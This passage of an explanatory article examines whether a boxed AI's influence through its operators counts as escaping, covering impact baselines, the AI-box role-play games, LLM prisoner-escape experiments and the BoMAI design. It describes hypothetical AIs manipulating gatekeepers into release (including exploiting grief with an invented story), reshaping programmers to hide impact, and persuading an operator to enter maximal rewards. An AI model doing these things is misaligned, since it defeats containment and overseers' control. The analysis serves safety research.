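# Do effects an AI has through its human operators count as leaving the box?

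## What an AI's footprint is, and why people in the path make it hard to define

A boxed AI is an AI system that its keepers run in isolation so that it can affect the outside world only in ways they allow. The usual picture is a computer with no network connection, no machinery to control and a single channel for its answers, often a text screen. Researchers have proposed boxing as a precaution in case an AI system becomes more capable than its builders and pursues something they don't want. An AI that is allowed only to answer questions is called an oracle. The boundary between the inside of the box and everything else can be a physical wall or a line drawn in a mathematical model.

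The operator is the person who reads the AI's answers and can act on them. An operator who can also release the AI, or something it has made, is a gatekeeper. The AI's external footprint is the set of changes outside the boundary that people attribute to the AI under some stated definition. That definition has to specify which changes to attribute to the AI when every change passed through a person who could have done otherwise.

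Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes boxing as the theory of machines that are "allegedly" safer because they have very few manipulable channels of causal interaction with the outside universe. The entry counts the human operators as part of that universe, and as the part an AI is most likely to manipulate through any remaining channel.

### Early statements of the problem

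The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still examine and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is inherently impractical. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their house with only a thin data line to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, ten years of the prisoner's thinking take about five minutes of the masters' time.) Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The quotation marks are Vinge's, but the advice need not be false or useless, and the masters might follow it because it was good. The thought experiment assumes that they would follow it and that extra thinking time makes up for knowing little about them,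 so it illustrates Vinge's intuition more than it proves his claim.

Philosophers have since made the point more generally. Suppose the keepers build a virtual world from which nothing can leak out. An AI that affects no one outside that world is useless, so the keepers must at least watch it, and watching lets out information that changes them. Because they can also release the AI, whatever changes them can change whether it stays inside. A capable system might describe the diseases it could cure if they let it out. Even without a conversation, a system with access to human texts could learn enough psychology to behave, within its own world, in ways that lead an observer to release it. A leakproof box would therefore have to keep out information about people, and even that would probably work only for a while against a system much cleverer than its keepers.

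Arbital treats this as a design problem whose central difficulty is to describe a channel that an AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information important enough to affect larger events. Its example is a box that reports only whether certain theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs in standard set theory. It seems possible to extract this information safely, but nobody knows how to do anything of great consequence with it.

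Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI affects the world through its answers, so the trouble doesn't come from flaws in the box. People have acted out the gatekeeper's predicament in role-play games, with one player typing as the AI.

### A causal graph with three nodes

The simplest model of the situation is a chain:

AI's output → operator's decision → outside world

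Each arrow means that a change in the item on its left can change the item on its right. No arrow runs directly from the output to the outside world, because a working box blocks that direct effect.

Causal modelling gives the chain a precise meaning. Each variable has an equation that fixes its value from the variables that directly affect it and from background conditions, such as the operator's mood that morning. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) formally sets out three steps for working out what would have happened under a different output. The modeller first uses what actually happened to update her estimate of the background conditions. She then replaces the equation for the output with a constant, the alternative output, and runs the remaining equations forward.

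Write W(o) for the state of the outside world when the output is o, and W(o′) for its state when the output is o′ and the background conditions are the same. The simple definition of the footprint follows:

The footprint of output o, compared with o′, is everything outside the boundary that differs between W(o) and W(o′).

The comparison output o′ is the baseline. Often it is silence.

A human decision fits easily into this machinery. In the models that *Human Control* (2023) uses, a decision variable starts out with no equation. Once the modeller specifies a policy, meaning a rule that takes what the decision-maker observes and returns a choice, the decision behaves like any other variable. The calculation then treats the operator as a component that passes effects along according to a rule, but it doesn't establish whether that is a fair way to treat her.

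Counting every difference has a more basic problem. Arbital's *Low impact*, which discusses how to make an AI complete a task with a "minimum footprint", points out that every physical event has some tiny effect on every later event it can reach. Twitching a thumb moves distant atoms by an infinitesimal amount. Read literally, the simple definition therefore includes practically everything in every output's footprint. A usable definition has to pick out the changes that matter, and deciding which ones matter depends on human values, which the definition was supposed to do without.

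A numerical example, with invented figures, makes the definition easier to work with. Suppose a boxed AI examines test data on a batch of medicine, and the operator must decide whether to recall the batch.

| Situation | Chance that the operator recalls the batch |
|---|---|
| Nobody has built the AI | 5% |
| The AI is running but gives no answer | 10% |
| The AI answers "clean" | 2% |
| The AI answers "contaminated" | 90% |

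Compared with silence, the warning raises the chance of a recall by 80 percentage points. This is its total effect, meaning the difference it makes through all causal routes combined.

Now suppose the operator read the warning and did recall the batch. She might have recalled it anyway. In 100 such situations, the warning leads to 90 recalls, and silence would have led to 10. So at most 10 of the 90 recalls would have happened without the warning, and at least 80, or about 89%, depended on it. A recall belongs to the footprint only if it depended on the warning. The operator may sincerely believe that she acted on the warning even when she would have recalled the batch without it.

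### The dilemma

If effects through the operator count, then the recall is a change the AI caused in the outside world. So is a doctor's choice of a better drug or an engineer's repair of a bridge, when it follows from an answer someone requested from the AI. If "staying in the box" means leaving no external footprint, then every answer that people put to use counts as leaving the box.

If effects through human operators don't count, a boxed AI's footprint is empty whatever it writes, because its output can reach the outside world only through the operator's decision. Suppose a gatekeeper reads the AI's message, believes it and connects the machine to the internet. Under this definition, the gatekeeper acted outside the boundary, but the AI did nothing there up to that moment. The event that the box exists to prevent would therefore count as harmless.

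An obvious compromise, exempting whatever follows from the task the operator set, exempts too much. Arbital's example is an AI with the task of painting all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and nobody wants the AI to prevent that by obscuring their vision, so some consequences need to be exempt. But the paint might consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves, and exempting every consequence of the painting would cover that too. Likewise, if a gatekeeper asks an oracle whether it would be safe to release it and it answers yes, the exemption would cover her releasing it, because the release follows from an answer she requested.

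### Small signals, large actions

A person can turn a very small input into a very large effect. A one-word message from an AI, "contaminated", can lead its operator to have a drug pulled from a thousand pharmacies. The operator and her institution supply the energy and resources, so limiting the AI's own power or the length of its messages does not directly limit the effects.

Some of these amplified effects look like accidents, and it seems wrong to attribute them to the AI in the same way. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice over Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they think it shouldn't count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung the election.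 They propose describing the world by a long list of variables and comparing, in advance, the probability of any particular set of values with the AI on and with it off. Nobody could predict which way the apricots would push the vote, so the difference is close to zero.

That handles the voter fairly well. It does much less for the operator with the medicine, because she responds to warnings predictably, so the 80 points can be predicted in advance. The better an AI can model its readers, the more of its effects on them it can predict. Arbital also objects that any rule that counts only foreseeable effects might excuse releasing a poison as long as nobody knows who will get hurt.

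### People respond to reasons

The AI could bring about the 90% chance of a recall in two ways. It could report a real contaminant and show the operator the test result, or it could invent a story about a dead child to target an operator who has recently lost one. If the chance of a recall is the same either way, the three-node graph is identical, the total effect is 80 points in both cases, and the footprint contains the same recall. Most people would still say that the AI did something to the operator in the second case that it didn't do in the first.

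Informing someone means giving them true and relevant facts. Persuading them means changing their mind by argument or appeal. Manipulating them means changing their choice by bypassing or exploiting their judgment.

Researchers broadly agree on how persuasion, coercion and manipulation differ, but agree less on the exact boundaries between them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) starts from the idea that all influence works through a target's reasoning and decisions rather than physical force. On its account, a persuaded target comes to prefer the requested action after taking in information, arguments or framings, while a coerced target acts to avoid a bad consequence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if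 the evidence holds up when the person examines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction as contentious in practice.

Part of the difficulty is that "manipulation" covers several properties. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four: whether the system's training rewards it for changing people (incentive), whether it acts as if planning to do so (intent), whether the person is unaware of the attempt (covertness), and whether the person ends up worse off (harm). Some of these can be present without the others. An open threat, for example, isn't covert. A system may have an incentive to influence someone and never act on it, and a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, produce a highly manipulative message without any incentive to do so. A definition based on incentives will therefore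 classify some cases differently from one based on effects.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a graph can cleanly separate the operator's beliefs, fears and preferences into different nodes, because it is hard to say where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin. An analyst would need that separation to count some routes through the operator and leave out others. Even informing her isn't obviously innocent, since an AI can steer a decision a long way with only true statements by choosing which facts to report and in what order.

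### People also respond to silence

The table of recalls has two rows in which the AI gives no answer. The operator recalls the batch 5% of the time when no AI exists and 10% of the time when the AI is silent, perhaps because she takes the silence as a bad sign. The effect of the warning is therefore 80 percentage points if the baseline is a silent AI, 85 if it is a world without the AI, and 88 if it is the answer "clean". None of these is the true figure, because each compares the warning with a different alternative.

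Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which nobody successfully switched the AI on. To make that world possible, they send the starting signal through a noisy wire that very occasionally blocks it. The baseline therefore includes the reactions of the AI's builders, who would wonder why a machine that was almost certain to start had failed, and would probably try again. Armstrong and Levinstein propose an unusual use for a box, hiding from people whether the AI is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its existence.

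Work on machines that pay a penalty for side effects has compared other baselines. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers three:

- The starting state. Any change since the beginning counts, including changes the machine had nothing to do with, so the machine gains a reason to stop them.
- Inaction throughout. The comparison is with a world in which the machine never did anything. A machine that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back to be smashed, because the vase breaks in the comparison world.
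- Stepwise inaction. The comparison at each moment is with doing nothing instead of the latest action, given everything the machine has done so far.

The starting state is a poor baseline for an operator because people often change their minds. Many of these changes are good, as Carroll and colleagues note, such as when a reader becomes better informed by the news. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the stepwise baseline aims to allow for the responses of other agents, including humans. But doing nothing may not be neutral either, and the same paper gives the case of an agent that predicts its own inaction would lead to a shutdown. Also, if an AI has used fifty messages to win an operator's trust, the stepwise baseline for the fifty-first already includes that trust.

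A fixed baseline can even reward an AI for controlling people. Arbital describes an AI that minimises its measured impact by editing its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it stayed inactive. Its footprint, as measured by their later actions, is then zero.

The definition fails in a different way when another source would have given the same advice. Suppose a second boxed AI would have issued the same warning about the medicine if the first had not. The recall would have happened anyway, so it doesn't count toward the first AI's footprint, and by the same reasoning it doesn't count toward the second's. Each AI's footprint is then almost zero, even though the two together change a great deal. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this problem for pairs of AIs that can substitute for each other.

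### Four test scenarios

Any proposed definition of the footprint ought to give a sensible answer in each of these cases.

- The requested answer. An operator asks whether a batch of medicine is contaminated. The AI truthfully answers that it is, and she recalls the batch.
- The argued release. A gatekeeper reads an argument for letting the AI out. The premises are true and the reasoning is sound. She checks it, agrees and opens the box.
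- The manipulated release. The AI gets the same gatekeeper to open the same box by exploiting her grief with an invented story.
- The silent AI. An operator knows that the AI is running. It gives no output. She takes the silence as a warning and shuts down a factory.

The two halves of the dilemma give these results:

| Scenario | If effects through the operator count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
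| Requested answer | In the footprint | Outside it |
| Argued release | In the footprint | Outside it |
| Manipulated release | In the footprint | Outside it |
| Silent AI | Depends on the baseline | Outside it |

Neither column separates the requested answer from the manipulated release, though most people would want a definition to do at least that. The argued release is harder because the right verdict is unclear. The gatekeeper used her judgment properly, so an account based on respect for her reasoning would treat the release as her own act. An account based on containment would attribute it to the AI, because the AI is now outside the box as a result of its output.

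Whether the silent AI had an effect depends only on the baseline. It changed nothing compared with a baseline of silence, but compared with a world in which nobody built it, a factory stands idle. No restriction on what the AI may write would have kept that factory running.

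## The AI-box role-play experiments

Whether a gatekeeper would open the box because of something she read is partly a question about people, so one can in principle test it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, started doing so with volunteers in 2002. He had been arguing with people who thought a sealed computer with a single text channel would be safe because its keepers could always say no. Yudkowsky replied that an AI far more capable than any human would make the keepers want to say yes. His opponents couldn't imagine what it could write to do that, so he offered to play the AI himself.

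Two people, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper, talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resolve beforehand, as firmly as he likes, not to let the AI out. If he holds out, the AI player pays him a small sum. The players publish the outcome but keep the conversation secret.

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let the AI out.

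Yudkowsky later described three more games. By then people were offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out, so these gatekeepers stood to lose their own money, whereas the earlier ones had only given up a chance at $10 or $20. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had won both of the earlier small-stakes games, so his total is three wins in five.

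The gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes game has confirmed that sequence. This player had planned to ignore the money out of curiosity about Yudkowsky's methods. The player doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky's two losses fit that view, but three games are too few to show that the money made the difference.

### What the protocol counts as a release

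After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future players, and it contains a strict definition of leaving the box. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let the AI out. Three things explicitly don't count:

- The AI player tricks the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question.
- The gatekeeper accepts a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, a machine that would build things at the scale of molecules.
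- The gatekeeper gives the AI "input-only" internet access, which lets it request web pages. (A request also sends something out, because whoever makes it chooses the address, and the computer at the other end may act on it.)

Yudkowsky concedes in the rule itself that a real AI could obviously use the blueprint or the web requests to get loose. The definition therefore comes apart from the footprint almost at once:

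| What the gatekeeper does | Does the AI player win? | Does the AI's output change the outside world? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to release the AI, and does | Yes | Yes |
| Types the release phrase by mistake | No | Yes, if the phrase opens the box |
| Accepts the blueprint and builds the device | No | Yes |
| Grants limited internet access | No | Yes |
| Recalls a batch of medicine on the AI's advice | No | Yes |

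The narrow rule suits the dispute Yudkowsky wanted to settle. His opponents believed that nobody could persuade them to release an AI once they had decided not to. If a trick with the keyboard counted, a win would show only that the gatekeeper had been careless. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint may have been foolish, but he can still truthfully say that nobody persuaded him to let the AI out. To refute him, the AI player has to persuade him to do so.

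The rule is a poor definition of a footprint for the same reason. It examines only one mediator (a variable on the causal route from the AI's output to the outside event), the decision to release the AI, and ignores everything else the operator might do because of what she read. The protocol narrows the test further by assuming that the gatekeeper has both the recognised right and the physical ability to free the AI. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but the game doesn't simulate this unless the players agree otherwise.

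A release can also count as "voluntary" when the gatekeeper has been deceived. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, but within the game he may lie about anything. The gatekeeper has to understand that she is releasing the AI and choose to do it, but all her reasons can be false. Both the argued release and the manipulated release described earlier would therefore count as wins for the AI player. The requested answer about the medicine would not, and neither would the case of the silent AI whose operator shut down a factory. This rule at least separates the requested answer from the manipulated release, which neither half of the dilemma did, but it does so based on what the gatekeeper did, regardless of how the AI got her to do it.

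Under the protocol, the AI succeeds if the gatekeeper freely chooses to let it out, whereas in law another person's free and informed choice is often a reason to trace responsibility no further back.

The argued release, in which the gatekeeper checks the argument before she agrees, is also hard to stage in a game because the protocol has the AI player supply the result of every simulated test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has produced one, and both must carry on as though it were real. If she inspects the AI's source code, she sees whatever the AI player tells her she sees. She can refuse to be impressed, and the rules let her be as illogical as she likes, but she cannot independently check whether a claim about the AI is true.

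### The AI player who lost after the nanobots got out

In one later game, the AI player played for two hours and twenty minutes against an anonymous gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, declaring tests illegal and leaving to consult colleagues. The gatekeeper never agreed to release the AI, so the AI player lost. But by the end, the fictional AI had access to the medical databases of the top 500 hospitals in the United States and to round-the-clock video from people's phones. It had also designed nanobots, microscopic robots, which the gatekeeper's side had released into the atmosphere. The robots had satellite positioning and received up-to-date information from the country's public health agency.

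That world differs in two ways from one in which the AI had stayed silent. The databases and the video carry information inwards, so they mainly affect what the AI can learn about people and therefore what it can write next. The nanobots are a very large physical change outside the boundary. Under the protocol, releasing them did not count as releasing the AI, because they were something the AI had made and not the AI itself. The losing player accepted the verdict but remarked that in real life this would amount to the AI being out.

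In the story, the gatekeeper's engineers had verified the design, but readers of the account disagreed about how bad the result was. One thought that the AI could easily have left a small loophole that made the robots dangerous, because people are bad at spotting what will damage an ecosystem. Another replied that engineers have long experience of analysing programs and blueprints, and would treat a needlessly complicated design as a warning. If the first reader is right, the gatekeeper knew that he was releasing robots but didn't know what he was releasing them to do. A rule about "knowing" release has to specify whether the first kind of knowledge is enough. The protocol doesn't need to, because it already excludes gifts of this sort.

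Yudkowsky suggested a future version of the game in which the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan Horse gift. A third-party judge would listen to the chat and decide whether that had happened. He warned that this version would need much more time and said he had none to spare for it.

A judge brings the game closer to a test of containment, but he still needs a criterion for telling a Trojan Horse from other gifts. True advice about contaminated medicine is also a gift that changes what happens outside the box. Presumably a Trojan Horse is a gift that lets the AI do things its keepers didn't mean to allow, so the judge would have to know which effects they did mean to allow. He would also have only text to go on. The nanobots never existed, so there would be no fact about whether they contained a hidden flaw unless the AI player had written one down beforehand.

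Even the edge of the box can be unclear in a game. Another player invented a damaged AI that needed repairs and power, and afterwards worked out that a gatekeeper could have let its unpowered fragments out and still declared it "in the box". The protocol gives the gatekeeper the final word in any dispute, so the person whose behaviour is under test also decides where the boundary lies. An outside judge might have called the fragments an escape, or might have ruled that being outside without electricity doesn't count. (The question never came up, because his gatekeepers were too cautious to let even the fragments out.)

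Yudkowsky's other proposed variants change who holds the power to decide:

- A committee of gatekeepers, all or most of whom the AI must convince.
- One gatekeeper who plays a whole committee.
- A gatekeeper who is physically able to free the AI but has no right to.
- A committee whose members can each open the box but have the right to do so only together, while the AI talks to any of them in secret.

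The last two would test something closer to ordinary security, because an AI that persuades an unauthorised person has left the box just as much as one that persuades its authorised keeper.

He later suggested a much harsher game, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and has announced that he will do so immediately. The AI player has time for about one sentence. Several readers objected that a gatekeeper who refuses to read anything had no reason to build the AI. One proposed scoring gatekeepers by how much value they get from the AI before they destroy it. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment*, a post about another alternative to the game, argued that the difficulty lies in getting useful information out safely, but later retracted the remark. The original game leaves out this difficulty, because the gatekeeper knows that the AI player has no real cure for cancer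 to offer and that he loses nothing by turning one down.

### Later games

The best-known replications come from a player who uses the name Tuxedage. After losing his first game as the AI in January 2013, he claimed that winning was "ridiculously easy". *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two more games he played to back this up. As gatekeeper, he held out against a player called Fjoelsvider, and when he played the AI, a gatekeeper called SoundLogic let him out.

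Tuxedage had come to think that the original rules made things too easy for the gatekeeper, who could answer "k" to every message without reading it, or browse the web while the AI player typed. His own rules forbid both. By the end of 2013 he gave his record as three wins and three losses, which matches his reported games if his win as gatekeeper is left out. In the post reporting his victories, he also says that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly, which is hard to reconcile with "ridiculously easy".

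A reader later asked SoundLogic whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right. After some thought, SoundLogic said no, and described the decision as closer to a long phase of wanting the AI out than a momentary lapse. Under the protocol, this was a voluntary release. A stricter definition might require the gatekeeper to still endorse the decision after the conversation ends, and this release would not meet it. But people also regret decisions they reached through fair argument, so later regret doesn't prove manipulation.

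Nearly all players keep their transcripts secret, but *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes one, published with the gatekeeper's consent. Pinkgothic played the AI under Tuxedage's rules, expected to lose, and won. Before the game, the gatekeeper put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%, saying he meant to keep the AI in by any means. He gave a real question-answering AI a 25% chance against himself and an 80% chance against the average person. For the role-play, the players agreed that the gatekeeper headed the project, that his staff trusted him to judge whether the AI was a threat, and that nobody knew whether it was friendly. They lost part of the log to connection problems and reconstructed it from memory soon afterwards.

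In 2024 the gatekeeper lost again. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) recounts brushing off the challenge at first because losing seemed impossible. The AI player, Ra, was a housemate, and the two typed to each other from separate rooms. No money was at stake, and they hadn't registered the game publicly beforehand, though a few friends knew about it. The conversation lasted about four hours. By Datawitch's summary of the rules, a gatekeeper who holds out for two hours automatically wins, so on that reading Datawitch had already won before releasing the AI. Yudkowsky's looser protocol lets play continue for as long as the AI player can keep the gatekeeper talking.

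AI players also publish their defeats. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, an AI player describes forfeiting to a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil, in a game with a witness and no money at stake. The player's plan depended on the rule that a gatekeeper must keep reading, and a commenter pointed out that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for a shutdown. The player had just wanted to win, and another commenter asked why anyone would want to win in a way that gives no evidence about the claim under test.

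### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal, but some later writers have treated them as stronger evidence. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) presents his games as an experiment to validate the worry that an AI could escape confinement. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites his wins and the replications as grounds for denying two-way conversation to an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. It mentions that his gatekeepers had a financial reason to refuse, but omits the two who did refuse. The advice may well be right, but a handful of games between humans can't establish where that level is.

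The best argument for the games needs only one win, but that win must be genuine. Yudkowsky's opponents couldn't imagine any words that would make them open the box. If even one person who was determined to keep it closed then opens it for a merely human opponent, that is a reason to distrust this kind of confidence, however many other gatekeepers hold out.

Secrecy makes that hard to establish. Yudkowsky wanted it so that nobody could read a transcript, say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and feel safe. A commenter on Datawitch's post objected that secret games give rather little evidence of a release, because the gatekeeper might have taken a bribe or pretended to lose to make people take AI risk seriously. The commenter also thought a published log would let readers notice if a gatekeeper had given in too easily. As a compromise, someone else suggested that a trusted third party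 read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether there was a bribe.

An outside reader went through the log of SoundLogic's game and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Datawitch defended secrecy, saying that the conversation had included things unfit for a public forum and would have gone differently without privacy.

Publication had roughly the effects each side predicted. After reading pinkgothic's log, one person wrote that they would never do what this gatekeeper did if they were worried the AI might be unfriendly, which is the reaction Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid. The same reader still found the log convincing evidence that somebody would let a boxed AI out. A more sceptical reader didn't quite believe the result but accepted that it seemed to be a real one, and would not accept that about the secret games.

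The choice of players is another weakness. When Yudkowsky wrote the protocol, his policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, though he later said that the gatekeepers in the three high-stakes games seemed merely curious. People who fit the policy seem likely to be hard to persuade, but a critic in the online discussion *AI in a box* argued that it also favours people who already take the danger of AI seriously, and who might therefore see some good in a result that publicised it. Yudkowsky has said that he used no special trick, offered no bribe and kept to the spirit of the rules, but readers have disagreed about whether an appeal to publicity would break them.

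Nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. The two most prolific AI players won six of their eleven games between them, which would be a remarkable success rate. But gatekeepers who win after two uneventful hours have little to write about, so AI wins may be overrepresented in the published reports. Under Datawitch's post, one commenter who had won as a gatekeeper without reporting it raised the possibility of publication bias, and another described an easy win against a friend in about 2015.

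Then there are the stakes. Every gatekeeper knows that no AI is waiting on the other side, so typing the phrase costs at most some money and some pride. Several of Datawitch's readers suspected that gatekeepers lose because they don't care enough. One offered to play for up to $100,000 of his own money against $10,000 and predicted that nobody would accept. Another commenter compared the game to prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day and rarely get out. (A hospital worker replied that escapes aren't so rare, although the examples didn't show that anyone had talked a guard into helping.)

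Datawitch answered that the game also handicaps the AI. It has a few hours where a real one might have years, it can't copy itself out of the box, and the person playing it isn't superintelligent. These handicaps don't necessarily balance the low stakes, but Datawitch thought a win for the AI despite them was at least weak evidence. Datawitch also thought that a gatekeeper who held out would have shown little about resisting a real superintelligence. The two views are consistent, because someone who is almost certain that the gatekeeper will win learns much more from a loss than from a win.

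Having a person play the AI also leaves out some of the keepers' advantages. A commenter on *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested* was confident that boxing would work, given a list of things that keepers can do to a machine-learning model but can't conveniently do to a human test subject. For example, keepers can restore a model to an earlier state and repeat the same conversation. Another commenter agreed that such measures restrict an AI severely but expected them to become useless above some level of intelligence, and a game between two people can't show what that level is.

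### Language models in the roles

Researchers can now use a language model on either side of the conversation, and the closest published version uses models on both. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, generated 2,000 conversations between a model playing a prison guard and another playing a prisoner. They told the prisoner to seek either an extra hour in the yard or escape, and told the guard to keep order. In each conversation, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and human readers judged whether the prisoner had achieved its goal.

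Two of the five models mixed up their roles so often that the researchers dropped them. The other three gave these results:

| Model | Prisoner gets yard time | Prisoner escapes | Prisoner assigned to escape never tries to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65.3% | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Command-r | 50.5% | 5% | 68.1% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 6.5% | 47.9% |

The low escape rates don't cleanly measure how well the guards resist, because many of the prisoners never asked. The yard-time column matters more for deciding whether effects through human operators count as leaving the box. If only escapes counted, Llama 3's prisoners would appear to have had almost no influence, although they changed the guard's decision in nearly two-thirds of the conversations in which they wanted yard time. The nanobot game has the same structure, but the stakes of the concession are far higher. The guard's assigned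 personality also affected the prisoner's chances, so the rates partly reflect how the researchers wrote the roles. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a language model acting as guard may be persuaded by different things than a person would be.

Controlled trials have tested AI persuasion on human listeners. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, but getting someone to open a box is a more specific task.

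In October 2025 an experimenter adapted the AI-box game for Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude played the boxed AI in one version and, in another, an investigator questioning an AI played by a human. In both, Claude identified the scenario in its written reasoning from the start as a recreation of the AI-box experiment. As the investigator, it also considered whether the set-up was an attempt to get it to help "release" an AI. The human gatekeepers had also known that they were playing a game.

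## A design that locks the operator in with the AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose putting the operator inside the box with the machine, whereas the gatekeeper in the AI-box games sits outside it. Their system, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), is a mathematical design that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds. The design is exact enough to prove theorems about, and they hope that people who later build practical systems can copy the features that make it safe.

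BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means it acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The people using it give high rewards when it does the task they have in mind. But if a sufficiently capable learner could take over the world and get rid of everyone able to interfere, it could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. The design is meant to ensure that BoMAI would get no reward from doing this.

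### The room and the door

The computer stands in a sealed room with one door. BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step it shows text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door moves by filling in an empty reply and a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator comes back and begins it, which locks the door again.

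"Myopic" describes the objective. BoMAI chooses its texts to maximise the reward it expects in the current episode, and later episodes count for nothing:

maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

Here m is the number of steps, and BoMAI calculates the expected value using the world model it currently considers most probable. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided the true world model is among those it considers.

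The operator is there to judge tasks that need a human judge, such as producing a good argument or a promising research plan, not to guard the AI. For simpler tasks, a program could type the rewards instead.

The walls have to contain the operator as well as the computer. In the proposed construction, she sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal shield against radio signals. She reads the screen through the glass and types by blocking laser beams with her hands. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think her job would still be much safer than a coal miner's. They also consider whether she could signal to the outside by moving around to block neutrinos, which pass through almost everything,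 but a human body stops one only every few years.

### Where the arrows go

During an episode, the causal graph is short:

AI's texts in episode i → operator and room → rewards for episode i

Once the door opens, a longer route exists:

operator and room → outside world → operator and room in episode i+1 → rewards for episode i+1

BoMAI's texts can change the outside world, because the operator leaves and acts on what she has read. The outside world can then affect rewards in later episodes. But the texts of episode i cannot affect the rewards of episode i through the outside world, and those are the only rewards BoMAI is maximising when it writes those texts.

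With an ordinary box, changing the operator's mind is already an external effect. This design puts her inside the boundary until the door opens, so any change in her beliefs during the episode is internal, as is the reward she types. What she does afterwards is an external effect, and it counts towards the external footprint under any definition that includes effects through people.

But BoMAI has no incentive to choose those outside effects. An AI has an incentive to influence an event if there is a causal route from its action, through that event, to something its objective depends on. A text can have an enormous effect on the outside world without any such route. Other proposals leave the operator outside and change the objective, for example by rewarding only answers that nobody reads or by ignoring chosen causal routes through a person.

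### An episode of 100 steps

Some invented figures show how this works. An episode has 100 steps, and the operator asks for ways to treat a disease. She types 0.6 at each step for work that looks useful. BoMAI could follow any of these plans:

| Plan | Reward, steps 1–30 | Reward, steps 31–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose and explain treatments throughout | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Do the same, but at step 30 persuade her to leave and connect the machine to the internet | 18 | 0 | 18 |
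| Persuade her from the start to type 1 whatever appears on the screen | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The second plan gives up 42 points of reward, however much power the machine would gain after she left. Changing the figures can't make it better than staying, because rewards are never negative and no ending can score lower than seventy zeros. The two plans tie only if she was going to type 0 for the rest of the episode anyway. The decision that wins a role-play game for the AI player would stop BoMAI's rewards.

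The third plan beats honest work, and nothing in the design discourages it. The operator's mind lies directly on the route to the reward.

In one version of the first plan, BoMAI recommends a treatment that works. In another, it recommends one that looks equally convincing but makes thousands of people ill after the operator publishes it. Both versions earn 60, and BoMAI's algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, so BoMAI has no incentive either to cause the illness or to avoid it.

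Cohen posted online an earlier version of the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), and one commenter illustrated this point with wind farms. If a boxed AI recommended building them, they might kill birds and cause a plague of pests, but by then the episode would be over and nobody could penalise the AI for its bad advice.

### The reward in the computer's memory

The graph describes the actual situation, but BoMAI plans with a model of it that it has to learn. Even a model that has predicted everything correctly so far can give BoMAI the wrong incentives.

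Cohen and colleagues give an example. Once the operator has typed a reward, the number sits in a memory cell of the computer. One model of the world treats the reward as the number she typed. Another treats it as the number the computer has stored. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, so experience can't tell them apart. But the second model contains a route that the first does not:

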